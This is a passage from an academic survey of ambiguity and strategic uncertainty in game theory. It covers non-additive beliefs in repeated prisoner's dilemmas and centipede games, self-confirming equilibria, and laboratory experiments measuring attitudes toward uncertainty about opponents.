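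The restriction is also harder to impose on several players at once, because a set that suits one player's information may not suit another's. Andrew Ellis has shown that if players begin with the same view of the uncertainty and are all dynamically consistent and consequentialist, they behave like expected-utility maximizers. Enlarging the set seems less objectionable for beliefs about an opponent than for the urn, because there is usually no known fact about the opponent, like the urn's 30 red balls, that the larger set would contradict.

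### A twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma

Backward induction solves a game that has a last move by finding the best choice at that move, then at the move before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma twice and see each other's first choice before making the second. In each round both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In the second round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. First-round choices can't change this, so both players defect in the first round too, and each gets 2 in total.

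Dow and Werlang showed that this reasoning can fail when beliefs are non-additive. Their equilibrium requires only that the actions a player expects be best responses. Suppose each player expects the other to follow plan A, "cooperate, then defect whatever happens", but does not completely rule out plan B, "defect, then cooperate only if the other player cooperated in the first round". Each player gives A a weight of 0.6, B a weight of 0, and the two together a weight of 1. The table shows what a player earns over both rounds.

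| | The other follows A | The other follows B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Defect, then defect | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.8 |

A pessimist assigns the missing weight of 0.4 to the worse payoff, so defecting twice is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. Cooperating in the second round only lowers a player's payoff, so plan A is the only best response. Each player expects only A, and these beliefs form an equilibrium. Both players cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, and each gets 4 instead of 2.

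Cooperating in the first round guarantees a payoff of 4 under either plan and is the better choice whenever the weight on A is below 2/3. A Bayesian who assigned probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B would also cooperate, but that belief could not be part of an equilibrium because B is not a best response. Under the capacity, B alone has zero weight, so it does not have to be a best response, but it still makes defection less attractive.

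In 1982, David Kreps and three co-authors explained early cooperation without ambiguity, by giving each player a small probability of facing an opponent who is not rational in the usual sense. Dow and Werlang relate their result to this one, but their players face no such opponent, which makes the players' doubts harder to explain. Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Extensive Games*, observes that these players know that the other maximizes but do not work out what the other will therefore do. Dow and Werlang's defense that players need not be logically omniscient is weak here, because the missing conclusion is only one step away. B requires cooperation in the last round, where defection is always better, so a player who took that step would exclude B and defect from the start.

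The equilibrium also treats each player as choosing a complete plan once, before the game begins. Lo adds the requirement that every plan a player might use be a best response at each point the player thinks the game may reach, given the player's beliefs at that point. Ambiguity can still change the result. In one of Lo's games, Rowena can end the game immediately, giving each player a payoff of 1, or pass the move to Colin, who has three options.

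- If Colin chooses r, the game ends with a billion for Rowena and 1,000 for Colin.
- If Colin chooses k or m, Rowena then chooses L or R without knowing which of the two he chose. Colin prefers k to r if L is at least 50% likely, and m to r if R is at least 50% likely.

One of L and R must be at least 50% likely, so with a single prior Colin never chooses r. Rowena would then get 0 by passing the move, so she ends the game. If Colin instead thinks that the probability of L is between 0.1 and 0.9, he evaluates k at 0.1 and m at 0.9, their worst cases. He therefore chooses r, and both players are far better off. As with Rowena's choice of C in the game with Colin's non-additive beliefs, this works only if randomizing does not count as protection against ambiguity, because some mixture of k and m beats r whatever the probability of L. Ambiguity also has no advantage if Rowena can see whether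 Colin chose k or m. Colin can then believe that she would probably choose R after k and L after m, and an ordinary Nash equilibrium supports the same outcome.

### After an unexpected move

Backward induction also requires players to keep assuming that an opponent is rational even after the opponent has just done something irrational. Rothe illustrates this with a game in which the second player, Colin, can either stop at once and get 4 or let the game continue. If he continues, he and Rowena choose simultaneously, with these payoffs (Rowena's first).

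| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | −99, 0 |
| B | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Colin can get at most 3 by continuing, so continuing does not maximize his payoff. Under backward induction, Rowena nevertheless expects him to play L, which is better for him whatever she does, and she chooses T. She risks losing 99 to gain 1, assuming that someone who has just made a mistake will not make another. In Rothe's account, Rowena instead concludes that Colin is irrational. She has no idea what an irrational player will do, so she considers the worst case and chooses B.

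If Colin gets only 2 by stopping, continuing may be sensible, since he would get 3 if Rowena chose B. Suppose Rowena initially thinks that Colin is irrational with probability 0.001. In equilibrium, a rational Colin continues about 10% of the time. When Colin continues, Rowena cautiously assumes that an irrational Colin would certainly have done so, and raises the probability that he is irrational to 0.01. T is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as B. She chooses each half the time, so Colin gets 2 on average by continuing, the same as by stopping. If her initial probability is 0.01 or more, she always chooses B and a rational Colin always continues.

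Rothe's general concept, perfect Choquet equilibrium, assumes that players correctly predict rational opponents and judge irrational ones by the worst case. In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect throughout. A rational opponent will defect in the second round, and a completely pessimistic player assumes that an irrational one will too, so neither player sees a gain from cooperating in the first. This is the backward induction outcome, but Rothe's players reach it without having to assume that an opponent who has departed from it is still rational. If players instead believed that irrational opponents follow plan B, they could cooperate early, but Rothe finds this belief as difficult to justify as the unusual opponents in the model of Kreps and his co-authors.

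An unexpected move also causes a technical problem for Bayesian players, because Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after an event that had probability 0. Theorists can therefore support many different equilibria by choosing those beliefs freely. Eichberger and Kelsey (2004), in *Sequential Two-Player Games with Ambiguity*, point out that the Dempster–Shafer rule, which Rothe also uses, does determine beliefs after such a move as long as players have some doubt. Suppose a player gives the expected move a weight of 0.9 and all the other moves together a weight of 0. After one of the other moves, Bayes' rule would involve dividing by 0, but the Dempster–Shafer rule divides by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. As the doubt shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach Bayesian Nash equilibria, and which ones they approach depends on the form of the doubt.

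### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) introduced a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. On the last move, if the second player stops, she gets 11 and the first player gets 7. If she continues, each gets 10. One move earlier, the first player can stop with 8 for each of them, and one move before that, the second player can stop with 9 for herself. Each player would rather stop than let the other stop on the next move, so by backward induction, the first player stops immediately, although both would gain if the game ran almost to its end.

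Ambiguity can keep the game going, but only with some optimism. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, study players with neo-additive beliefs who update prior by prior and plan consistently. On the second-to-last move, the first player expects the other to stop next, which gives 7, but could get 10. With doubt d and pessimism a, continuing is worth

7 + 3d(1 − a),

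so the player continues if d(1 − a) is at least 1/3. A total pessimist always stops. In general, Eichberger and colleagues find that ambiguity-averse players never cooperate in this game, while a moderate liking for ambiguity can sustain cooperation over many moves. They also suggest that optimism can delay agreement in bargaining, because each side starts with ambitious demands and only moderates them after they fail.

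Surprises matter here too. If E is the event that a player has just observed, and π(E) is the probability the player gave it, prior-by-prior updating changes the degree of doubt to

d / (d + (1 − d) · π(E))

and leaves the pessimism unchanged. Suppose the first player was sure that the game would end earlier. Reaching the second-to-last move then had probability 0, so the doubt becomes 1, and the player continues if a is at most 2/3. Even someone who is somewhat more pessimistic than optimistic would continue at that point.

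Under the same formula, the new doubt equals the old one if the player was certain that E would happen and is larger otherwise, so it can never fall. Rothe's rule has the same property for doubts about an opponent's rationality. Both rules can therefore represent how a surprise undermines confidence, but not how confidence grows with experience.

*Uncertainty Aversion and Backward Induction* obtains a similar pattern without optimism, by limiting how averse rational players are to uncertainty about irrational ones. If the game is long enough, the rational players continue early and stop late. *A notion of subgame perfect nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* requires optimal choices at every stage. It finds that this requirement still allows early cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but does not explain when people stop in the centipede game.

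Rosenthal's own solution is to treat the other player's later moves like moves by chance, give each a subjective probability, and then apply backward induction, so it uses no ambiguity. As an example, he supposes that a player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in expected payoff between the two.

On the last move, stopping is worth 1 more than continuing, so the second player stops with probability 0.9. On the move before, continuing is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 to the first player, against 8 from stopping, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. On the move before that, continuing is worth 0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 11 = 8.66 to the second player, against 9, and the probability of stopping falls to about 0.64. Continuing becomes more likely with each step back, and is certain before the calculation reaches the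 first move.

Rosenthal supports this approach by asking people to consider a choice between taking a sum of money and passing the move to a stranger described as very sensible. The stranger could then either give them a million dollars and take one dollar, or leave both with nothing. When asked how large the sum would have to be to make them indifferent, people always named less than a million, so people do not treat others' rationality as completely reliable when the stakes are high.

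He applies the same reasoning to Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a chain with branches in 20 towns faces one potential competitor in each town in turn. A competitor gets 2 if the chain accommodates it, 0 if the chain fights, and 1 by staying out. The chain earns 2 in a town by accommodating an entrant and 0 by fighting, so by backward induction it always accommodates and every competitor enters. But a competitor should stay out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 1/2. If competitors think fights are more likely when the chain has more towns left to protect, many of the early ones will stay out.

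The centipede game therefore gives little reason by itself to abandon single probabilities. The important step is to stop treating the other player's rationality as certain, and Rosenthal does this within expected utility. His approach doesn't explain the probabilities, which he calls a major gap. Eichberger and colleagues need only two numbers for each player, d and a, and derive the rest from equilibrium. But a person's d and a can't be read directly from records of past play, which can supply Rosenthal's probabilities.

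### What experience teaches

Players could also learn by watching what happens. A hunter who has met hundreds of partners ought to know how often they hunt stag, and strategic uncertainty would then reduce to ordinary risk. This is a good defense of the standard approach when players see everything relevant, but they often see only the consequences of their own actions.

A self-confirming equilibrium is a steady state in which each player's action is a best response to beliefs that the player's observations never contradict. Players' beliefs about the consequences of actions they haven't tried can therefore stay wrong indefinitely. Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987 under the name "conjectural equilibrium", and Fudenberg and Levine developed it independently in 1993.

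Suppose the hunters of a large village are paired at random each morning, and each sees only his own catch. Nine in ten always hunt stag, and the rest always hunt hare. The stag hunters learn from their catches that 90% of partners join in, which makes Stag worth 3.6, so they continue. The others bring home a hare whatever their partners do, so they learn nothing about how others hunt. If they believe that fewer than three quarters of the village hunt stag, they never discover their mistake. In a Nash equilibrium they would know the true share and switch. Any share of stag hunters from 3/4 to 1, or a share of 0, can persist in a self-confirming equilibrium, but the only Nash equilibrium shares are 0, 3/4 and 1.

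The hare hunters in this village have wrong beliefs, and ambiguity plays no part. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) studies players who know that their experience leaves some questions open and who dislike that uncertainty. In its main example, one player can take a sure payoff, say 1.25, or play one of two guessing games in which the opponent chooses heads or tails. In the low-stakes game, a correct guess pays 2 and a wrong guess pays 1. In the high-stakes game, they pay 4 and 0. The two players' interests are opposed, and a large population again plays the game repeatedly.

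A player with a single prior thinks at least one of heads and tails has a probability of 50% or more. The low-stakes game is then worth at least 1.5 to them and the high-stakes game at least 2, so they never take the sure 1.25. No one can remain in the low-stakes game either. Players there would learn that heads and tails are equally common, because if one side were more common, they would always guess it and their opponents would respond. They would then know that the game is worth exactly 1.5 and move to the high-stakes game, so everyone ends up there.

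Suppose the players have smooth ambiguity preferences, with the square root as φ. A player in the low-stakes game knows from experience that it is worth 1.5. Not having tried the high-stakes game, the player may think it equally likely that all opponents there choose heads and that all choose tails. Guessing heads is then worth the same as a sure payoff of (0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √0)² = 1, so the player stays in the low-stakes game. A player who takes the sure 1.25 and has equally extreme beliefs about the low-stakes game values that game at (0.5 × √2 + 0.5 × √1)² ≈ 1.46, and so would switch to it. A much more ambiguity-averse player, who uses the maxmin rule and considers every distribution possible, values the low-stakes game at 1 and the high-stakes game at 0, and takes the sure 1.25 forever.

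Battigalli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever payoffs are observable, meaning that players can work out their own payoff from what they see after each play. The set of self-confirming equilibria then grows as players become more averse to ambiguity.

1. In a steady state, players know the average payoff from the strategy they use. Its value contains no ambiguity, so it does not depend on their attitude to ambiguity.
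2. Untried strategies have uncertain average payoffs. For any given beliefs, more aversion lowers the value of these strategies or leaves it unchanged.

If a player does not want to switch from the current strategy, a player with the same beliefs and more aversion to ambiguity will not want to either. Every steady state of players with single priors therefore remains a steady state when they are ambiguity-averse, and the set of steady states is largest under the maxmin rule. Ambiguity aversion biases players toward the status quo, even though they gain nothing from habit itself.

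The example depends on two assumptions. First, players must not treat a coin toss as protection against ambiguity, because a player who tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails has an expected payoff of 2 in the high-stakes game whatever the opponents do. Second, players must care only about their payoff in the current round. In the village, a hare hunter who tries Stag loses at most 3 each time, and if the trials persuade him to switch, he gains an average of 0.6 every morning afterwards. A hunter who expects to live for many years should therefore try Stag a few times, unless he is almost certain that the trials will fail. The status quo bias is thus most plausible when trials can cause large losses or people rarely get to repeat them, as with a country's defense policy.

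### When every model of the others is wrong

Self-confirming equilibrium assumes that a player's beliefs allow for the truth, or at least for something that looks the same to the player. Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, drops this assumption. Each player has a set of models, and possibly none of them fits the data. In equilibrium, the player puts weight only on the models closest to what happens, as measured by relative entropy, and chooses a best response to those beliefs.

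Suppose the weather is fair half the time. A hunter's partner prefers to hunt stag in fair weather and hare in foul weather, whatever the hunter does, and always does so. The hunter learns each evening what his partner did, but all his models assume that the weather does not affect the partner's choice. In the model closest to the truth, the partner hunts stag with probability 1/2, so the hunter always chooses Hare and earns 3. He would earn 3.5 on average if he hunted stag in fair weather only, but with these models he will not learn to do so, however many days he observes.

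Unlike this hunter, the players in Formenti's master's thesis suspect that all their models are wrong. In a self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification, each player has a set of models that the feedback from equilibrium play cannot refute, and judges actions by a version of the misspecification rule of Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues. A player may then distrust even a correct model.

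This distrust removes the advantage that familiar actions had in the argument of Battigalli and colleagues. Suppose 80% of the village hunts stag. A stag hunter knows this and earns 3.2 on average, so if he trusts the figure he has no reason to change. With the entropy penalty, he still hunts stag if λ = 10 but switches to hare if λ = 2, which represents greater distrust. The steady state with 80% stag hunters then disappears. Formenti shows that, for this reason, more uncertainty aversion need not enlarge the set of steady states.

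A Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies may also fail to be self-confirming in this sense. In the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, any fear that the share of stag hunters is not 3/4 makes Stag worth less than a hare, so stag hunters would switch. Even with λ = 10, Stag is worth only 2.84. Formenti defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action that players use remains optimal when they start from the correct model but do not fully trust it. With λ = 10, the mixed robust equilibrium has 79% of the village hunting stag instead of 75%. Robust Nash equilibria exist if the penalties vary continuously, and they are always self-confirming under misspecification. The two concepts coincide if players see everything the others do. In general, better feedback reduces the number of steady states.

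Formenti recovers the earlier results by assuming that payoffs are observable and that the penalties are consistent with observation, so that in effect players fear only distributions that would have produced what they have seen. Robust Nash equilibria are then ordinary Nash equilibria, and more aversion to uncertainty again enlarges the set of steady states. Players with long records have little reason to fear other distributions if the village does not change, but if new families keep arriving, the records go out of date and it seems reasonable to fear that they are wrong.

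## What experiments show

People who meet often can learn how others behave, so most laboratory tests have strangers play an unfamiliar game once. Nash equilibrium predicts poorly in many of these games, but it is much harder to show that ambiguity is the reason.

### Measuring strategic uncertainty

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known evidence that strategic uncertainty matters. In each of several rounds, people in groups of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A person's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort, so any level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 for the round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Within a few rounds the lowest effort was 1 in every group. This outcome is consistent with Nash equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing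 any of the other six levels.

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2009) devised a way to measure such doubts, which Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*. Participants chose between a sure payoff and an option that paid €15 if at least a given fraction of the others also chose it, and nothing otherwise. The sure payoff varied from €1.50 to €15, and people typically switched to it once it was high enough. Someone who switches at €9 values the uncertain option at about €9, so if they are risk-neutral, they think it has about a 60% chance of success.

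A person with a low switching point may think the others are unlikely to cooperate, may dislike risk, or may dislike depending on other people. Heinemann and colleagues could allow for risk by comparing the switching points with those for lotteries with known odds, but they could not separate the other two causes. Bruttel and colleagues also point out that the sure payoff is part of the game, so each sure payoff defines a different game, and a switching point gives the exact value of the uncertain option in only one of them.

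Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli (2018) used the same method for stag hunts and for entry games, in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Most people switched once in the stag hunts but several times in the entry games. Reasoning such as "he will enter, so I should stay out, but he will expect that" could easily produce several switches, while a fixed attitude to uncertainty is unlikely to.

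### Are opponents like urns?

If opponents are ambiguous, people should prefer bets with known odds to bets on other people. Camerer and Karjalainen found this preference on average in 1994. In Pulford and Colman's *Ambiguous games* (2007), 195 people chose one of two games and then an action in it. In one game the co-player was indifferent between the strategies. In the other the co-player was one of several types, each with a different dominant strategy. People generally preferred the first game. Half of them knew that the types were equally likely. This knowledge significantly reduced the preference among people who expected to wait a week for the outcome.

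The experiment shows that participants disliked unknown odds in a game, but those odds concerned the co-player's type. Anyone who knew the type would also know the action, so this is closer to payoff uncertainty than to the hunters' problem. The odds in the "known-risk" game are also partly a guess, because an indifferent person need not choose each strategy equally often.

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper had participants play games of strategic complements and strategic substitutes against a grandmother or a game theorist. Calford (2016) reports that they found grandmothers the greater source of ambiguity. The theory of non-additive beliefs would suggest this, since it is harder to be confident about how a grandmother will play. However, a player who assigns a single probability to each opponent's action could make the same choices. In a stag hunt, a player who thinks a game theorist 90%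 likely to hunt stag and a grandmother 70% likely might hunt stag with the first and hare with the second, with no ambiguity in either belief.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking people what they expect. Ben Greiner did this in a study of bargaining games, some of which gave the partner power over the participant's payoff. According to Bruttel and colleagues, people paid high prices to avoid depending on their partners, even though they thought the partners' decisions would probably be favourable. If people reported their beliefs accurately, an expectation of unfavourable decisions cannot explain why they paid.

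Kelsey and le Roux (2015) found more ambiguity aversion in a game than in bets on a three-color urn. The game was an extended version of the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Calford notes that the study also found unexpected correlations between the two measures, and that risk aversion, which the experiment did not measure, might explain them.

Some people prefer ambiguity about their opponents' play. Asen Ivanov (2011) inferred attitudes to ambiguity from a game that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. He classified 32% of his subjects as ambiguity-loving and 22% as ambiguity-averse. These results fit models that allow optimism better than concepts that give all players the maxmin rule, such as those of Lo and Klibanoff.

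As Ellsberg noted, subjects may suspect that the experimenter has rigged the urn, which also complicates these comparisons. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, treat Ellsberg's task as a game against a second player who decides what goes into the urn. If that player gains when the bettor loses, a bettor with ordinary beliefs has good reason to avoid the ambiguous color. Studies that use urns as a neutral benchmark could mistake this for ambiguity aversion.

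### Trust and betrayal

A person who depends on someone else also risks betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) found that people in a trust game were more reluctant to depend on the second mover when it was another participant than when it was a lottery. They attributed the difference to betrayal aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more when someone has chosen to inflict it.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) propose that part of the explanation is what they call social ambiguity: people treat uncertainty about human acts as special even without strategic interaction, and this component underlies all strategic ambiguity. Bruttel and colleagues report that Li and her co-authors found that ambiguity attitudes affect the decision to trust. In a related study without strategic interaction, Farjam (2019) found that people preferred uncertainty from a computer to uncertainty from other people.

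Replacing a person with a lottery removes the possibility of betrayal, any concern for the other's payoff and, if the lottery's odds are known, the ambiguity. A difference in behaviour between the two conditions therefore does not show which of these changes caused it. In Chark and Chew (2015), people played a coordination game against either a person or a die, with a safe outside option, and the source of uncertainty did not significantly change their choices.

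### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion together

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion both make safe actions attractive, so an experiment that measures only one may attribute to it the effects of both. Calford measured both and then had the same people play this game, with payoffs in Canadian dollars and the row player's listed first.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 20 | 14, 12 |
| B | 14, 20 | 25, 12 |
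| C | 18, 12 | 18, 22 |

A risk-neutral row player with a single probability belief never chooses C, because A or B always has an expected payoff of at least 19.5. The column player, knowing this, chooses X, and the row player then chooses A. X and A are the only rationalizable actions. A row player who knows nothing about the column player and uses the maxmin rule values A and B at 14 and C at 18. Because C is then possible, every other action is too. A sufficiently risk-averse row player with a single probability belief may also choose C. The experiment relies on the assumption that people do not toss a coin between A and B to protect themselves against ambiguity, because doing so would rule out C for a risk-neutral player.

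Calford analyzed the 116 of 206 participants who answered all the relevant comprehension questions correctly and whose attitude to risk was clear. The table shows the share of each group that chose A, with group sizes in brackets.

| | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | 74% (57) | 58% (19) |
| High risk aversion | 61% (18) | 41% (22) |

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion both shift choices in the expected direction, but only the difference between 74% and 41% is statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that attitudes to uncertainty matter and weaker evidence that ambiguity aversion matters by itself. Among ambiguity-neutral people, high risk aversion lowers the share choosing A by 13 percentage points. If ambiguity aversion had not been measured, the effect would appear to be 20 points, because 55% of people with high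 risk aversion were also ambiguity-averse, against 25% of those with low risk aversion.

About a quarter of the people in the first cell did not choose their only rationalizable action, although they understood the payoffs. Calford suggests that some people may see ambiguity in an opponent's choice but not in a draw from an urn. Doubts about the column player's rationality would have the same effect.

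In a further treatment, column players first saw their opponent's choices in the tests of risk and ambiguity. They always chose X when the opponent had shown low risk aversion and no ambiguity aversion. X was chosen 56% of the time when the opponent was highly risk-averse but ambiguity-neutral, and 30% of the time when the opponent had shown both high risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. The published version, *Uncertainty aversion in game theory* (2020), concludes that beliefs about an opponent's attitude to risk had a larger effect than beliefs about their attitude to ambiguity.

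People reasoned well about opponents once they had this information. Without it, about three quarters of column players chose X regardless of their guess about the opponent's attitudes. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for Nash equilibrium include knowledge of the other player's payoffs, measured in utility, which strangers in a laboratory apparently lack.

### Pessimism in one game, optimism in another

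Bruttel and colleagues designed their experiment to separate players' attitudes toward other people from their beliefs about them. In their stag hunt, the riskier action pays €25 if the other player also chooses it and €5 otherwise. The safer action pays €20 if the other player also chooses it and €15 otherwise. Their entry game uses the same amounts, but each action pays its higher amount when the other player chooses the opposite action.

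Participants stated how many of ten others they expected to choose each action, and the lowest sure amount they would accept instead of playing. They did this for the action they had chosen and for the one they had not. They also valued lotteries with the same payoffs, first with known odds and then with unknown odds. If p is a participant's stated probability of the higher payoff, the model values the action at

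(p + s) · u(high) + (1 − p − s) · u(low) − k.

The shift s is positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. The constant k measures dislike of the source of uncertainty itself, such as a reluctance to depend on a person. The two stated amounts determine s and k once the lotteries with known odds have revealed the participant's utility function u.

The researchers ran the experiment with 228 people in Berlin in 2021 and based their main analysis on the 126 who gave consistent answers. The median s was −0.065 in the stag hunt, 0.214 in the entry game and 0 for the lotteries with unknown odds. The median k did not differ significantly from 0 in any of the three. When the researchers included all 228 people, the median s kept its sign in both games, but tests on the averages gave less clear results.

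Participants in these experiments showed no general dislike of depending on other people, contrary to what Greiner's study had suggested. Their optimism also varied with the game, whereas Eichberger and Kelsey treat it as a personal characteristic. In both games the median participant gave extra weight to the other player choosing the opposite action, which reduces the value of a stag hunt and raises the value of an entry game.

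The extra weight did not help people in the entry game. Of the 126 people, 101 chose the safer action, which pays more if the other player takes the riskier one. The safer action earned about €16 on average against opponents who behaved like this group, and the riskier one earned about €21.

The method depends on people stating the beliefs they act on. Someone who reports a 60% chance of cooperation but privately believes it is 50% will appear to have an accurate belief and a pessimistic attitude. Researchers cannot observe the private belief, so distinguishing a pessimistic attitude from a pessimistic belief depends partly on trusting the answers.

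### Goeree and Holt's anomalies

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) collected ten games in which people behave as Nash equilibrium predicts for some payoffs but not for others. In *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, Eichberger and Kelsey (2008) use neo-additive beliefs, with a degree of doubt d and a degree of pessimism a, to try to explain behavior in the five games that people played once and simultaneously.

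The values of the ambiguity parameters d and a come from Kilka and Weber (2001), who estimated them from choices about financial markets rather than from the games. Their estimates of d averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, and their estimates of a averaged 0.5 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.6. Using values from a separate study answers much of the complaint that the parameters can be chosen to fit any result.

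One of the five games is the traveler's dilemma, with claims from 180 to 300 cents and a reward and penalty of R cents. The only Nash equilibrium is again the lowest claim, 180. Nearly 80% of people claimed 185 or less when R was 180, and nearly 80% claimed 295 or more when R was 5.

Suppose d and a are both 0.5, R is 5, and a traveler expects the other to claim 270. If the expectation is right, a claim of 269 pays 274 and a claim of 299 pays 265, which is 9 less. In the best case, 269 still pays 274 but 299 pays 304, which is 30 more. In the worst case, where the other claims 180, both pay the same. The expectation has weight 0.5 and the best case has weight 0.25, so claiming 299 instead of 269 loses 4.5 and gains 7.5. The traveler therefore claims 299.

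If the traveler expects more than 282, undercutting is better. In the resulting equilibrium, players expect either 299 or a somewhat lower claim. With d and a both at 0.6, they expect 299 with probability 0.82 and 285 with probability 0.18. When R is 180, a claim of 299 loses 359 if the expectation is right. Hope cannot offset a loss that large, so both travelers claim 180.

The economist David Kreps devised another of the games. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first, and the share of people who chose each action.

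| | Left (26%) | Middle (8%) | Safe (68%) | Right (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (68%) | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| Bottom (32%) | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

Safe is the only action that is not part of any Nash equilibrium, yet about two thirds of column players chose it. Eichberger and Kelsey show that it is the best choice if d·a is at least about 0.1, and Kilka and Weber's average is 0.26. A row player who was certain of Safe would do better with Bottom, but the small chance of 200 makes Top attractive to someone with a little optimism. Loss aversion could also favor Safe, the only column action that cannot lose money, but 64% still chose it when Goeree and Holt added 300 to every payoff so that nobody could lose.

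### Explanations with a single probability

Nash equilibrium fails to predict the choices in the Kreps game, but expected-utility maximization can explain them without ambiguity. A column player who assigns Top a single probability between 4% and 89% does best by choosing Safe, and 68% of row players in fact chose Top. Against the column players' actual choices, Top earned about 58 on average and Bottom about 21. Most players on both sides therefore chose the best reply to what the other side did.

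Level-k models explain such choices by limiting how far people reason about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player thinks all of the opponent's actions are equally likely and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Rosemarie Nagel used this idea in 1995 to describe behaviour in an experimental game, and the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) extends it to a population with mixed levels.

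The next table compares this belief with Eichberger and Kelsey's account in four of the games. In the unequal matching pennies game, Top pays the row player 320 against Left and 40 against Right, and Bottom pays 40 against Left and 80 against Right. The column player gets 80 for playing Right against Top or Left against Bottom, and 40 otherwise. In the minimum-effort game, two players choose efforts from 110 to 170, and each earns the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for each unit of their own effort.

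| Game | Common choices | Nash equilibrium | Ambiguity | All actions equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler's dilemma, R = 180 | 185 or less | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Traveler's dilemma, R = 5 | 295 or more | 180 | 299 or somewhat less | 290 or 291 |
| Unequal matching pennies | Top 96%, Right 84% | Top 50%, Right 87.5% | Top, Right | Top, either column |
| Kreps game | Top, Safe | Safe never chosen | Top, Safe | Top, Safe |
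| Minimum effort, cost 0.1 | In the 160s (60%) | Any common effort | 170 | 164 |
| Minimum effort, cost 0.9 | In the 110s (50%) | Any common effort | 110 | 116 |

The crude belief does almost as well as the ambiguity model and has no parameters. It does worse in the fifth game, where players coordinate on a payoff of 90 or 180 each and the column player also has a safe option. When Goeree and Holt raised the row player's payoff for choosing the 90 action against the safe option from 0 to 400, the share choosing that action rose from 4% to 36%. A player who thinks all three columns equally likely would always switch to the 90 action. A mixture of reasoning levels or differences in optimism could explain why only some players switched. Eichberger and Kelsey calculate that about 21% would switch if attitudes were spread evenly over Kilka and Weber's range.

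The two accounts agree so often partly because of the average parameters. When a is 0.5 and the opponent has two actions, doubt has the same effect as moving the player's probabilities closer to even. In matching pennies, a row player who fully expects Right but has d = 0.52 behaves exactly like one who thinks Left is 26% likely.

Quantal response equilibrium, introduced by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, keeps the assumption that players have correct beliefs but drops the assumption that they maximize perfectly. Like Rosenthal's players in the centipede game, they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. In the usual form, which Eichberger and Kelsey (2007) set out in a draft of their article, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ · its expected payoff). If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player approaches a best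 reply. In equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs are calculated from the other's actual choice probabilities, including mistakes.

This explains the traveler's dilemma well. When R is 5, claiming too much costs little, so some people claim a lot, which makes high claims sensible for others. When R is 180, such mistakes are expensive and rare. In matching pennies, the column players' mistakes keep the probability of Left above 1/8, which makes Top the better choice.

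The size of the effect is harder to match. With λ = 0.05 for both players and payoffs in cents, the model predicts 82% for Top and 22% for Left, compared with 96% and 16% in the experiment. No common λ raises the prediction for Top above about 85%. A λ of about 0.28 for the row player and 0.045 for the column player gives an exact fit, but this uses two parameters to fit two numbers. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed that quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game of this kind if the distribution of errors is unrestricted.

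Eichberger and Kelsey argue that their model is easier to test than these rivals, because λ and the level of reasoning have no meaning outside the game. The claim about levels seems too strong, because an experimenter could measure a person's level in one game and use it to predict choices in another. The parameters in their own model come from other people making other decisions. Eichberger and Kelsey recommend a direct test that first measures each participant's attitudes, but did not run one. The change in optimism between Bruttel and colleagues' two games suggests that the model would have difficulty passing such a test.

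Other explanations change the assumptions about what players want. Boylan and Grant found that concern for fairness does not predict behaviour in the unequal matching pennies game. Risk aversion does better in some games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) estimated a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.44 from people's choices in matching pennies games and 0.31 from the same people's choices between lotteries. Calford suggests that unmeasured ambiguity aversion may account for the gap, though the gap is less than twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

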